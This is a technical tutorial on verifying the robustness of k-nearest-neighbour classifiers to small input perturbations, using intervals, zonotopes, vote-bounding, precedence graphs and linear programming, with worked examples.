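The solution is to enclose the kinked line between two parallel straight lines. Take the quantity $c+a\epsilon_1$ with $a>0$ and $-a<c<a$, so that it changes sign within the region. Plotted against $\epsilon_1$, its absolute value is a V that starts at height $a-c$ on the left, touches 0 at $\epsilon_1=-c/a$ and ends at height $a+c$ on the right. The upper line joins the two ends of the V, and the lower line has the same slope and passes through its tip:

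$$c\,\epsilon_1+\frac{c^2}{a}\;\le\;|c+a\epsilon_1|\;\le\;c\,\epsilon_1+a.$$

The V is convex, so it stays below the line joining its ends. It stays above the lower line because that line's slope $c$ is between $-a$ and $a$, the slopes of the V's two arms.

The abstract absolute value is the line halfway between these two, plus a fresh noise symbol $\epsilon_f$ for the gap:

$$|c+a\epsilon_1|\;\longrightarrow\;\frac12\Big(a+\frac{c^2}{a}\Big)+c\,\epsilon_1+\frac12\Big(a-\frac{c^2}{a}\Big)\epsilon_f.$$

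The fresh symbol represents the unknown position between the lines. The term $c\,\epsilon_1$ preserves part of the dependence on the input. This dependence is strongest when the tip is near one end of the region, where the gap between the lines almost closes. If the training value is exactly in the middle of the region, then $c=0$ and the form carries no more information than the interval $[0,a]$.

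Neural network verifiers use almost the same construction for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* encloses ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a symbol for the gap. Since $|x|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$, applying the textbook's rule to the right-hand side gives the formula above.

This is enough to remove the false alarm about the 4 cm mushroom, whose width could move by 1.7 cm either way. With zonotopes, the width is $4+1.7\epsilon_1$ and the distance to the edible mushroom at 5 is $|-1+1.7\epsilon_1|$. Here $c=-1$ and $a=1.7$, so the abstract distance is about $1.144-\epsilon_1+0.556\epsilon_f$. The distance to the poisonous mushroom at 7 is $3-1.7\epsilon_1$, with no approximation. The difference is

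$$-1.856+0.7\epsilon_1+0.556\epsilon_f,$$

which is at most −0.6. The mushroom at 5 is therefore always closer than the one at 7, so for k = 1 the nearest neighbour is always edible.

For a single distance, though, the zonotope gives a looser bound than the interval. The form $1.144-\epsilon_1+0.556\epsilon_f$ ranges from about −0.41 to 2.7, although a distance can't be negative. The interval bound, [0, 2.7], is exact.

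Fresh symbols can also prevent terms from cancelling when they should. Suppose two training points both have the value 0 in some feature, and the input ranges over [−1, 1] in that feature. The feature adds the same amount to both distances, so it can't affect which point is closer. But if each absolute value gets its own fresh symbol, the two abstract terms can differ by as much as 1. The verifier can avoid this by reusing the symbol whenever two training values are equal, because both terms then have the same approximation error. For pixels with brightness 0, restricting the input to nonnegative values also works, because the difference then never changes sign.

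The affine forms could become very long with a fresh symbol for up to $n$ features of every training point. Ranzato and Zanella avoid this when verifying support vector machines by using reduced affine forms, which have one symbol for each input feature and one extra symbol for all the approximation errors. A distance then takes $n+2$ numbers to store, compared with two for an interval. The extra symbol stands for different errors in each distance, so when the verifier subtracts one distance from another, it must add the magnitudes of the two error terms instead of letting them cancel. Merging the fresh symbols doesn't make the comparison less precise if no two distances shared any of them.

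### Where intervals succeed and zonotopes fail

Squared Euclidean distance avoids the kink but brings in a curve. Squaring $c+a\epsilon_1$ gives

$$(c+a\epsilon_1)^2=c^2+2ac\,\epsilon_1+a^2\epsilon_1^2,$$

and an affine form has no place for $\epsilon_1^2$. The verifier has to replace it with a fresh symbol. Since a square is never negative, this symbol can range over [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], which is a refinement that Adjé and colleagues also use. For $(2+\epsilon_1)^2$, whose true range is [1, 9], the one-sided symbol gives [0, 9]. A symbol ranging over [−1, 1] would give [−1, 9].

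This replacement can make zonotopes fail where intervals succeed. Suppose the region is [0, 2], with k = 1 and training points at 0 (label A) and 4.1 (label B). The bisector is at 2.05, so every point in the region has label A. Interval arithmetic bounds the squared distance to the first training point by $[0,2]^2=[0,4]$ and to the second by $[2.1,4.1]^2=[4.41,16.81]$. Since 4 < 4.41, the dominance test returns "true" and proves stability.

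For zonotopes, the input is $w=1+\epsilon_1$. The two squared distances are

$$w^2=1+2\epsilon_1+\epsilon_1^2\;\longrightarrow\;1+2\epsilon_1+\epsilon_{f1},$$

$$(w-4.1)^2=9.61-6.2\epsilon_1+\epsilon_1^2\;\longrightarrow\;9.61-6.2\epsilon_1+\epsilon_{f2},$$

with both fresh symbols in [0, 1]. Their difference is

$$-8.61+8.2\epsilon_1+\epsilon_{f1}-\epsilon_{f2}.$$

At $\epsilon_1=1$, $\epsilon_{f1}=1$ and $\epsilon_{f2}=0$ this equals 0.59, so the test returns "unknown". But both fresh symbols stand for the same square, $\epsilon_1^2$, which can't be 1 and 0 at once. If the squares had cancelled, the maximum would have been −0.41, which is enough for a proof.

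The two training points are on opposite sides of the region here, so intervals lose no precision. Zonotopes fail only because the margin is so thin. They would succeed if the second point were anywhere beyond $2+\sqrt5$ (about 4.24) instead of at 4.1. With Manhattan distance they succeed even at 4.1, because the distances are then $1+\epsilon_1$ and $3.1-\epsilon_1$, and the first minus the second is at most −0.1.

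In general, replacing the squares adds $n\tau^2$ to the upper bound of the difference, which is small when $\tau$ is small. With 100 features and $\tau=0.02$, it adds 0.04. Interval bounds can be much looser. If each training value is 0.3 away from the corresponding input value, every feature contributes an interval from $0.28^2$ to $0.32^2$, and the total distance ranges from 7.84 to 10.24, a width of 2.4. So for small perturbations and many features, zonotopes will usually be more precise, though neither domain is always better.

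A small example from Ranzato and Zanella shows how large the difference can be. Their support vector machine computes a score from four squared terms, each involving both input features, and the label depends on whether the score is positive. Over a box with sides of length 2, intervals bound the score between −9.2 and 12.7, so they can't rule out a change of label. Reduced affine forms bound it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the label is the same throughout the box.

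### Using both, and what still gets through

Both dominance tests are sound, so a verifier can run both and accept a "true" from either. Ranzato and Zanella's verifier for support vector machines similarly combines intervals with reduced affine forms. For kNN, the interval test is a sensible first step because comparing two intervals takes a single operation, whereas comparing two affine forms requires going through all their coefficients.

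However, both tests fail on some cases that look easy. We can add a second feature to the last example, with the input's value for that feature also ranging over [0, 2] and both training points having the value 10. This feature adds the same amount to both squared distances, so the first point is still always closer. But the intervals become [64, 104] and [68.41, 116.81], which overlap. The zonotopes gain another pair of fresh symbols that don't cancel, which raises the maximum difference from 0.59 to 1.59.

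The quadratic zonotopes of Adjé and colleagues would be precise enough for this case. They extend affine forms with terms for products of two noise symbols, so $\epsilon_1^2$ remains a separate term and cancels when the verifier subtracts one distance from the other. In the general version, however, the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of symbols, and finding the exact range of a quadratic form is NP-hard, so Adjé and colleagues compute safe bounds on it instead.

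For kNN the problem is much simpler. Each feature has its own noise symbol, so a squared distance contains no products of different symbols. Its only quadratic terms are the squares $\tau^2\epsilon_i^2$, which are the same for every training point and cancel when two distances are compared. The difference is an affine form, whose range is easy to compute exactly. A verifier can get the same result without a quadratic domain by subtracting the two distance formulas before bounding them, which is the basis for comparing two training points exactly. Quadratic terms don't help with Manhattan distance, because no polynomial can exactly represent the kink in an absolute value.

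## Bounding the majority vote

A dominance test can establish that one training point is closer than another to every input in the region. For k = 1, a verifier can discard every training point that the test shows is always farther than some other point, and the classifier is stable if all the remaining points have the same label. For larger k, the label depends on a vote among the k nearest training points, which may differ between inputs in the region.

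### Many neighbour sets, few outcomes

With 1,000 training points and k = 5, there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of neighbours. Most of them never occur inside a small region, but checking them one at a time is still impractical for large k. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, note that the computation needed for such an enumeration grows exponentially with k. This growth may be unavoidable for exact answers. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, study the problem of finding a differently labelled input within a given Euclidean distance. Their algorithm takes time $n^{O(k)}$ for a dataset of size $n$. They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can solve it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$ with a fixed exponent $c$.

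However, many different neighbour sets produce the same label. With k = 5 and two labels, there are only six possible tallies, from 5–0 to 0–5, and two possible winners. Liu, Moore and Gray (2006), in *New Algorithms for Efficient High-Dimensional Nonparametric Classification*, separate three questions: which points are the k nearest, how many of them are positive, and whether at least $t$ of them are positive. A two-label classifier only needs the answer to the last question. Liu and colleagues used this to make ordinary classification up to 100 times faster than a highly optimised search for the neighbours, without changing any label.

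A verifier can benefit in the same way, because bounds on the tally can be enough. It doesn't need to know the order-k Voronoi cells, which are the sets of inputs that share the same k nearest training points. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) uses these cells to search for attacks.

### NAVe's four steps

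Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella implemented their method in a tool called NAVe (kNN Abstract Verifier). For each label, it computes a score interval, a lower and an upper bound on the votes the label can receive anywhere in the region.

1. **Sort the distances.** NAVe computes the abstract distance from the region to every training point and sorts the points by the lower bound of that distance. The first k points are the candidates.
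2. **Count certain and possible votes.** For each candidate, NAVe looks for a point outside the first k that has a different label and is not certainly farther away. If there is none, the candidate's label gains a certain vote, so both its bounds rise by 1. Otherwise the vote is only possible, and just the upper bound rises. Unless all k votes are now certain, NAVe then goes through the other training points. Any that is not certainly farther away than every candidate could take a candidate's place, so it adds 1 to its label's upper bound, up to a maximum of k minus the certain votes of the other labels.
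3. **Tighten the lower bounds.** Exactly k votes are cast, so a label receives every vote that the other labels do not.
4. **Return the labels that may win.** NAVe drops a label if another label certainly gets more votes, or if its upper bound is too low for it to win at all. With $|L|$ labels, a winner needs at least $\lceil k/\min(k,|L|)\rceil$ votes.

For the third step, write $\mathrm{lb}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ub}(l)$ for the bounds on the score of label $l$, and let

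$$\mu_l=\min\Big(k,\;\sum_{l'\ne l}\mathrm{ub}(l')\Big).$$

The other labels can take at most $\mu_l$ votes, so $l$ gets at least $k-\mu_l$. If $k-\mu_l>\mathrm{lb}(l)$, the verifier raises $\mathrm{lb}(l)$ to $k-\mu_l$.

Suppose k = 7 and two labels have the score intervals [2, 4] and [1, 3]. The second label gets at most 3 votes, so the first gets at least 4. The first gets at most 4, so the second gets at least 3. The intervals shrink to [4, 4] and [3, 3], and the first label wins. The published description of NAVe has the condition reversed, as $k-\mu_l<\mathrm{lb}(l)$, which must be a misprint because it would leave both intervals in this example unchanged and, wherever it applied, would replace a valid lower bound with a weaker one.

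With only two labels, the minimum score in the fourth step gives the same final answer without the tightening, but the tightening matters when there are more. Suppose that k = 5 and there are three labels, one with at most 2 votes and one with none. The minimum winning score is 2, which does not exclude the label with at most 2 votes. But the remaining label must get at least 3 votes, so the label with at most 2 cannot win.

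### A two-dimensional example

Let the input be (2, 4), and let each feature move by up to 1, so that the region is the box $[1,3]\times[3,5]$. The training set has two red points and a green one, and the classifier uses Manhattan distance:

| Training point | Label | First feature | Second feature | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | red | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| (8, 4) | red | [5, 7] | [0, 1] | [5, 8] |
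| (9, 4) | green | [6, 8] | [0, 1] | [6, 9] |

For k = 1, the only candidate is the red point at (1, 5). It is always at most 4 away, while the green point is always at least 6 away, so red is certain to get the vote. The score intervals are [1, 1] for red and [0, 0] for green, so the classifier is stable.

For k = 2, the red point at (8, 4) is also a candidate. Its interval [5, 8] overlaps the green point's [6, 9], so its vote is possible but not certain, because the green point might take its place. The score intervals are [1, 2] for red and [0, 1] for green. Tightening doesn't change them, because it requires red to get at least 2 − 1 = 1 vote, which is already its lower bound. NAVe can't rule out a 1–1 tie, so it returns both labels.

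For k = 3, all three points vote at every input. The score intervals are [2, 2] and [1, 1], which proves that the label is always red.

The failure at k = 2 is a false alarm. The first feature never exceeds 3, so the red point at (8, 4) is always exactly 1 closer than the green point at (9, 4), and red always wins by two votes to none. The same problem arose in one dimension, where intervals could not separate two training points on the same side of the region.

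Zonotopes only just fail here. The two training points have the same second feature, 4, which lies in the middle of the region. If each absolute value gets its own fresh noise symbol, the difference between the distances is

$$-1+\tfrac12\epsilon_{f1}-\tfrac12\epsilon_{f2},$$

whose maximum is exactly 0, and the dominance test needs a negative number. If the verifier reuses the symbol because the two training values are equal, the difference is −1 and the proof succeeds.

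### Why the count is sound

Even when a candidate makes a vote for its label certain, another point with the same label may be closer at some inputs and cast that vote instead. The lower bounds are still valid, but proving this takes a short argument.

Suppose that $n_l$ of the first k points have label $l$, and take any input $w$ in the region. If every candidate that earned $l$ a certain vote is among the k nearest points to $w$, the lower bound holds. Otherwise, let $z$ be one that is not. Every point outside the first k with a different label is farther from $w$ than $z$, so none of those points votes either. The other labels can then get votes only from their $k-n_l$ points among the first k, so $l$ gets at least $n_l$ votes, which is at least as many as its certain votes.

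For the upper bounds, NAVe excludes points that are certainly farther away than all k candidates, since they can never vote, and counts every other point until the label reaches its maximum. The last two steps use only the total number of votes and the fact that a winner never has fewer votes than another label. The returned set therefore contains every label that wins or draws anywhere in the region. If it contains only one label, the classifier is stable throughout the region.

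Stopping the second step early is safe with intervals but not always with zonotopes. With intervals, once the verifier reaches a point that is certainly farther away than a candidate, every later point in the order is too, because its lower bound is at least as high. With zonotopes, a later point can still be closer than the candidate. Suppose the region is [−1, 1] and the training points are at −3, −3.1 and 4. Their distances have lower bounds 2, 2.1 and 3, so the point at 4 comes last. The point at −3 is always closer than the one at −3.1, but at $w=1$ it is 4 away while the point at 4 is only 3 away. A zonotope verifier that stopped early could therefore miss a voter and declare an unstable input stable.

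### What score intervals lose

Score intervals bound each label's score separately, so they don't capture the fact that a vote gained by one label is lost by another. In the example with k = 2, the intervals [1, 2] and [0, 1] allow red to get 2 votes while green gets 1, although there are only two votes. Knowing the total number of votes makes up for this when there are two labels, because one score then determines the other, but it may not when there are three or more.

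Suppose the region is [−1, 1] and k = 7. Three points labelled A and two labelled B are so close that they always vote. The other two votes come from four points: one labelled A at −5, one labelled B at −5.1, and two labelled C at 5 and 5.1. As the input moves from left to right, the tally for A, B and C goes from 4–3–0 to 4–2–1 and then to 3–2–2. A always wins, because the B point at −5.1 votes only when the A point at −5 does too.

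The score intervals are [3, 4] for A, [2, 3] for B and [0, 2] for C. These allow a tally of 3–3–1, which also adds up to seven, so NAVe returns both A and B. The intervals do not record which scores occur together, and more precise distances would not help, since each bound is a score that really occurs.

### The m-th nearest neighbour

For two labels and odd k, there is a way to state the result of the vote without counting neighbours at all. Let $m=(k+1)/2$, the number of votes needed for a majority. Let $a_{(m)}(w)$ be the distance from the input $w$ to the m-th nearest training point labelled A, and let $b_{(m)}(w)$ be the same for B. Then A wins at $w$, however distance ties are broken, exactly when

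$$a_{(m)}(w)<b_{(m)}(w).$$

Suppose that the inequality holds and B still gets $m$ votes. Then a B point at distance $b_{(m)}(w)$ or more is among the $k$ nearest. At least $m$ A points are closer than that, so they vote too. This gives at least $2m=k+1$ voters, but only $k$ points vote. B therefore gets at most $m-1$ votes and A gets at least $m$. If the inequality is reversed, B wins by the same argument. If the distances are equal, either label can win, depending on which of the tied points vote. Barceló and colleagues picture this as a ball growing around the input until it contains $m$ points of one label.

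The classifier is therefore stable with label A if and only if the inequality holds for every $w$ in the region. If fewer than $m$ training points are labelled B, then B can never win.

Distance intervals give a simple test for this. Let $U_A$ be the m-th smallest upper bound among the distances to A points, and $L_B$ the m-th smallest lower bound among the distances to B points. At every input, at least $m$ A points are within $U_A$, and fewer than $m$ B points are closer than $L_B$. So if

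$$U_A<L_B,$$

the label is always A.

The test places every A point at its greatest possible distance and every B point at its smallest, then runs the ordinary classifier once. If A still wins, it wins everywhere in the perturbation region. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, use the same idea to check whether missing values in the training data could change a label. In their problem, each training point varies independently, and they prove that the check is exact for two labels. In a perturbation region, the distances all depend on the same input, so the check is only sound. Their result still implies that, for two labels and odd k, no sound method that uses only the distance intervals can prove more.

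NAVe with intervals sometimes proves less. Take k = 3 and these distance intervals:

- **Label A:** [4, 15], [4, 15], [0, 19] and [0, 19].
- **Label B:** [0, 19] and [16, 27].

Two A points are always within 15, and only one B point can be closer than 16, so A always gets at least two votes. With $m=2$, the test compares 15 with 16 and succeeds. But NAVe picks its candidates by lower bound, so it starts with the three points whose interval is [0, 19]. None of them adds a guaranteed vote, and the case stays undecided, with final score intervals of [1, 3] for A and [0, 2] for B.

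Intervals like these can occur. With ten features, Manhattan distance and $\tau=1$, a training point that differs from the input by 0.9 in every feature has the interval [0, 19], while one that differs by 5 in a single feature has [4, 15]. Sorting by lower bound favours points whose differences are spread over many features, even when they are farther from the original input.

### Counting pairwise comparisons

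The interval test still fails when two points lie on the same side of the region, so a version that uses zonotopes or exact comparisons is useful. For each B point, the verifier can count how many A points are certainly closer. If at least $m$ are, that B point cannot be one of the $m$ voters that B needs. So if fewer than $m$ B points remain, the label is always A.

For example, let the region be [−1, 1] and k = 3, with A points at 2 and 2.2 and B points at 3 and 3.2. The interval test compares $U_A=3.2$ with $L_B=2.2$ and fails. But zonotopes can prove that both A points are always closer to the input than either B point, so no B point survives and the label is always A.

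Wang and colleagues use essentially this count to find a radius within which no attack can succeed. Their method avoids enumerating neighbour sets, and its running time grows with the square of the number of training points and does not depend on k.

Even with exact comparisons, the count can miss stable inputs, because different A points may be closer than the same B point in different parts of the region. Take k = 1, Euclidean distance and the box where both features range over [−1, 1]. The A points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the B point is (0, 2.9). Some A point is always within $\sqrt2$ of the input, while the B point is never closer than 1.9, so the label is always A. But at (−1, 1) the B point is closer than the A point at (1, 0), and at (1, 1) it is closer than the one at (−1, 0). Neither A point is closer than the B point throughout the box, so the check does not rule out the B point.

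### Ties and even k

A proof based on strict inequalities holds under any rule for breaking distance ties, but a counterexample that relies on a tie may hold only under some rules. Barceló and colleagues, for example, label an input positive whenever some valid choice of the k nearest points has a positive majority. Suppose that k = 1, with a positive point at 5 and a negative one at 7, and that the region is [5, 6]. The two points tie at 6. Under their rule, the label is positive throughout the region. A verifier that allows either point to vote at 6 can't report the input as stable. The property to be verified should therefore include the tie-breaking rule.

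Draws in the vote are a bigger problem, because for even k they can fill whole regions. Barceló and colleagues give an example with k = 2, where the odd numbers on a line are labelled positive and the even numbers negative. Between 4 and 5, the two nearest points are 4 and 5, which have opposite labels. At 4, the nearest point is 4 itself and the next nearest is either 3 or 5, both positive. The vote is a draw at every point on the line, so a classifier that returns all tied labels is not stable at any point.

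Other classifiers break the tie. The rule in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) returns label 1 if it gets at least k/2 votes. With this rule, the classifier in the example labels every input positive, including the negative training points, so it is stable everywhere but useless for classification.

The m-th-neighbour condition has a more general form that covers even k. A gets at least $t$ of the k votes, however ties are broken, exactly when

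$$a_{(t)}(w)<b_{(k-t+1)}(w).$$

The reasoning is the same as before. If A gets fewer than $t$ votes, B gets at least $k-t+1$, so a B point at that rank or beyond votes while the t-th nearest A point does not. For odd k, setting $t=m$ gives the original condition. For even k, an outright win takes $k/2+1$ votes, so the condition becomes

$$a_{(k/2+1)}(w)<b_{(k/2)}(w).$$

If the classifier resolves draws in favour of A, then $t=k/2$ is enough. This is a weaker requirement, so more inputs will be stable.

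In the two-dimensional example with k = 2, red has a majority only if its second-nearest point is closer than the nearest green one. The upper bound for red is 8 and the lower bound for green is 6, so this interval test fails too. Even values of k require a wider margin, which is one reason to use odd values, as Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella did in their experiments.

### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the winner may not have a majority. If k = 5 and the tally is 2–1–1–1, the first label wins with two votes, although a majority requires $m=3$. A verifier can treat all the other labels as one and apply the m-th-neighbour test. If the test succeeds, the label has a majority everywhere and the classifier is stable. If it fails, the label may still win everywhere without always having a majority. Wang and colleagues observe that removing the majority is necessary for an attack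 to succeed but no longer sufficient.

NAVe's score intervals can sometimes handle this case, so the two tests can complement each other. Suppose the dominance tests prove that the same five points are always the nearest, and their votes split 2–1–1–1. Every vote is then certain, so the score intervals are [2, 2], [1, 1], [1, 1] and [1, 1], which proves that the first label always wins.

It is tempting to check each rival label separately instead, by placing the rival's points as near as possible and all other points as far away as possible. If the rival can't win even then, surely it can't win at all? For two labels that is correct, but Karlaš and colleagues warn that the method doesn't work for more. Suppose that k = 3 and that the distance intervals are:

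- **Label A:** [5, 10] and [5, 10].
- **Label B:** [1, 1].
- **Label C:** [5, 20].

To check B, we place both A points at 10 and the C point at 20. The voters are then B, A and A, so B loses by two votes to one. But if we move the C point to 5, the voters are B, C and one A, which is a three-way tie. Moving the C point closer helps B because C takes a vote from A. A verifier based on this check would wrongly exclude B.

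### Regression

kNN can also predict a number, usually by averaging the values of the k nearest training points. A verifier can find every point that might vote, as in NAVe's second step, and bound the average instead of the tally. For example, if two neighbours with values 10 and 12 always vote and the third has the value 11 or 20, the average is between 11 and 14. The property to be proved also changes, since predictions will usually vary a little. Instead of a single label, the verifier has to show that the output stays within some tolerance. If closer neighbours count for more, it needs bounds on the actual distances as well.

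The two-label vote applies again if the prediction is the median of the neighbours' values instead of their average. For odd $k$, the median is above a threshold exactly when at least $m$ neighbours have values above it, so the verifier can label each training point "above" or "not above" and apply the $m$-th-neighbour test. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) uses a similar link between numerical predictions and two-label votes to prove that altered training data can't move a prediction too far.

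## Deciding the cases that bounds leave open

Bounds on distances and votes are quick to compute, but they leave some stable inputs undecided. To decide every input, a verifier has to compare training points exactly and then work out which comparisons can hold at the same perturbed input. The comparisons are easy for the usual distances, and most of the computation goes into combining them.

### Comparing two training points exactly

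Take two training points $u$ and $v$ and a box with centre $x$. An altered input is $w=x+d$, where the attacker chooses each $d_i$ between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With squared Euclidean distance,

$$\sum_i (w_i-u_i)^2-\sum_i (w_i-v_i)^2 \;=\; D+2\sum_i d_i\,(v_i-u_i),$$

where $D=\sum_i (x_i-u_i)^2-\sum_i (x_i-v_i)^2$ is the difference at the centre. Both squared distances contain the same terms $w_i^2$, which cancel, so the difference is linear in the attacker's changes. It is largest when $d_i=\tau$ wherever $v_i>u_i$ and $d_i=-\tau$ wherever $v_i<u_i$, which adds

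$$S=2\tau\sum_i|u_i-v_i|.$$

By the same reasoning, its smallest value is $D-S$. This leaves three cases:

- If $D+S<0$, then $u$ is closer than $v$ everywhere in the box.
- If $D-S>0$, then $v$ is closer than $u$ everywhere in the box.
- Otherwise, the bisector meets the box, so the two points tie at some input.

The calculation takes about as long as computing a distance, and it has no false alarms. For the region [−1, 1] and the training points at 2 and 3, $D=4-9=-5$ and $S=2$. The sum is −3, so the point at 2 is always closer, which intervals could not show. For the region [0, 2] and the points at 0 and 4.1, where zonotopes failed, $D=-8.61$ and $S=8.2$. The sum is −0.41, so the point at 0 is always closer. A second feature that has the same value in both training points changes neither $D$ nor $S$, so the proof still works, whereas adding such a feature made the interval proof fail.

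If the features have different allowances $\tau_i$, for example because the verifier has excluded negative brightness values, $S$ becomes $2\sum_i\tau_i|u_i-v_i|$ and $x$ becomes the centre of the smaller box.

Manhattan distance allows a similar shortcut, although it has no squares to cancel. If $u_i<v_i$, the quantity $|w_i-u_i|-|w_i-v_i|$ never decreases as $w_i$ increases, so it is largest at the top of the feature's range. If $u_i>v_i$, it is largest at the bottom. One corner of the box is therefore the worst case for $u$ in every feature at once, and $u$ is closer than $v$ throughout the box exactly when it is closer at that corner. The earlier example had the box $[1,3]\times[3,5]$, a red point at (8, 4) and a green point at (9, 4). With the red point as $u$, a worst corner is (3, 5), which is at distance 6 from the red point and 7 from the green one, so the red point is always closer.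 This proves that red wins for k = 2, which NAVe could not show with intervals.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Exact comparisons can still fail to prove that a stable input is stable, as the earlier example of two A points and one B point showed. The reason is easier to see with a smaller region. Let the input be (0, 0), with $\tau=0.15$, k = 1 and Euclidean distance. Two training points, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), have label A, and a third, (0, 1.2), has label B. For either A point compared with the B point, $D=1-1.44=-0.44$ and $S=2\cdot0.15\cdot(1+1.2)=0.66$. The sum is positive, so for each A point, the B point is closer somewhere in the box.

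The B point is nevertheless never the nearest. It is at least as close as (1, 0) when

$$2.4\,w_2-2\,w_1\ge 0.44,$$

and at least as close as (−1, 0) when

$$2.4\,w_2+2\,w_1\ge 0.44.$$

The first condition holds at the corner (−0.15, 0.15) and the second at (0.15, 0.15). But adding the two inequalities gives $4.8\,w_2\ge0.88$, so both can hold only if $w_2$ is at least 0.183. The attacker can't raise $w_2$ above 0.15, so the label is always A.

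The interval test fails here too, because the ranges overlap. The squared distance to each A point lies between 0.7225 and 1.345, and the squared distance to the B point lies between 1.1025 and 1.845. These bounds are exact, so they cannot be tightened. The result depends on whether any single allowed input is closer to the B point than to either A point.

### One linear program per neighbour set

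Finding an input that satisfies several linear conditions at once is a linear programming problem. Such problems are solvable in polynomial time, and ordinary solvers handle thousands of conditions. For k = 1 and Euclidean distance, linear programming gives a simple exact verifier. To test whether label A is stable, the verifier takes each training point with another label and searches the box for an input at least as close to that point as to every A point. If it finds one, the classifier is unstable, because another label wins or ties there. If it finds none for any of these points, the label is A throughout the box.

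For larger k, a verifier can solve one such problem for each possible set of neighbours. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ sets for $N$ training points, according to a lemma in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019). The order-k Voronoi cell of each set is a convex polyhedron defined by $k(N-k)$ linear conditions, each requiring one point in the set to be at least as close to the input as one point outside it. The verifier must then find which polyhedra meet the box and collect their winning labels.

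With 1,000 training points and k = 5, each polyhedron has 4,975 conditions, and there are the same 8.25 trillion sets as before. Barceló and colleagues give a smaller description for two labels and odd k, based on their picture of a growing ball. B wins or ties if we can choose $m=(k+1)/2$ of the B points and set aside at most $m-1$ of the A points so that each chosen B point is at least as close as every remaining A point. It doesn't matter which other B points are nearby. With 500 training points per label and k = 5, each problem has only 1,494 conditions, but there are still about 2.6 trillion combinations, so the verifier has to discard most of them without solving their problems.

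### The precedence graph

Exact comparisons of pairs can decide many of the cases that bounds leave open, though not all. Ranzato and colleagues use an "adversarial proximity precedence graph" and divide the perturbation region into hypercubes. They report that this exact method certifies significantly more inputs than earlier ones. A verifier for Euclidean distance can combine these parts as follows, although their own tool may differ in detail.

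The graph has a node for each training point and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ whenever $u$ is closer than $v$ throughout the box. A path is a list of $k$ training points that could, given the arrows, be the nearest neighbours in order of distance. Each point must come after every point that has an arrow to it, and two points with no arrow between them may appear in either order. The verifier collects the most frequent label or labels on every path. If it collects only one label overall, the classifier is stable.

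For example, let the region be [−1, 1] and k = 3, with A points at −2.5 and 2.5 and B points at −3 and 3. The graph has one arrow from −2.5 to −3 and another from 2.5 to 3. A path can't contain both B points, because it would also have to contain both A points, and a path has only three points. Every path therefore has two A points and one B point, which proves that the label is always A.

The earlier tests fail on this example. The pairwise-comparison test needs two A points that are certainly closer than each B point, but there is only one. The interval test compares an upper bound of 3.5 for A with a lower bound of 2 for B. The paths are more precise because they record which training points can vote together.

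This also helps with more than two labels. In the earlier example with k = 7, the score intervals allowed a tie between A and B. A tie would require the B point at −5.1 to vote without the A point at −5. The graph has an arrow from −5 to −5.1, so every path that contains the B point also contains the A point, and A wins on every path.

A graph for the whole region is still not exact. In the example with A points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the graph has no arrows, so the B point alone counts as a path for k = 1. The verifier would collect both labels, although the B point is never the nearest.

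### Cutting the region into smaller boxes

One remedy is to split the region into smaller boxes and build a new graph for each. The input can vary less within a smaller box, so more pairs of training points have a definite order. Each new graph keeps the original arrows and adds others.

In the three-point example, a single cut at $w_1=0$ is enough. In the left half, $w_1$ is never positive, so $2.4\,w_2+2\,w_1$ is at most 0.36. The B point is as close as (−1, 0) only if this expression reaches 0.44. The graph for the left half therefore has an arrow from (−1, 0) to the B point, and by symmetry the graph for the right half has one from (1, 0). The B point can't be nearest in either half, so the only possible label is A.

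The position of the cut matters, because a cut at $w_2=0$ would settle the lower half but leave the upper half undecided. Both corners where the B point beats one of the A points would still be in the upper half. A rule that cuts the feature contributing most to $S$ would choose the second feature here, because the A and B points differ by 1.2 in it and by only 1 in the first.

With enough cuts, even the interval test can prove every stable input. Take two labels and an odd k, and suppose that A wins everywhere in the region. At each input $w$, the distance $a_{(m)}(w)$ to the m-th nearest A point is then smaller than the distance $b_{(m)}(w)$ to the m-th nearest B point. The gap between them varies continuously, and the region is a box that includes its edges, so the gap has a smallest value $g$, which is greater than 0. Now take a piece with centre $c$ whose corners are at a distance $r$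 from $c$. No Euclidean distance to a training point can change by more than $r$ between $c$ and another input in the piece. So the bounds from the interval test satisfy

$$U_A\le a_{(m)}(c)+r \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_B\ge b_{(m)}(c)-r.$$

If $2r<g$, then $U_A<L_B$ and the test succeeds. A verifier that keeps halving every undecided piece along each feature will therefore finish in finitely many steps.

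That number can be enormous. In the three-point example, $g$ is about 0.039, so by this argument a grid of 11 by 11 squares, or 121 boxes, is fine enough. With ten features, eleven slices per feature would give about 26 billion boxes. Exact comparisons needed only two boxes in the three-point example, which is a strong reason to use them.

Cutting also has trouble with some unstable inputs. If B wins outright somewhere, it usually wins in a whole neighbourhood, and cutting eventually produces a box that lies inside it. But if $\tau$ is exactly 11/60 in the three-point example, all three training points tie at (0, 11/60), on the edge of the region, and A wins everywhere else, so the classifier is unstable only because of that one point. Any box containing the point stays undecided, however small, so a verifier that only cuts would never finish unless it happened to test that exact point. A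 linear program finds it directly.

### Why the combined method is exact

The graph discards impossible neighbour sets with little computation, and linear programs can check the rest. A verifier can cover the region with boxes, build a graph for each, and then check for every path whether some input in the box is at least as close to each of the path's k points as to every other training point. It keeps a path only if such an input exists.

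This is sound. Any input $w$ in the region lies in at least one of the boxes. If the graph has an arrow from $u$ to $v$, then $u$ is closer to $w$ than $v$ is, so $u$ comes earlier when the training points are listed in order of distance from $w$. The first $k$ points in the list therefore form a path, which passes the linear test because $w$ satisfies the conditions. So the verifier collects every label that the classifier can return at $w$, and if it collects only one label in total, the classifier is stable.

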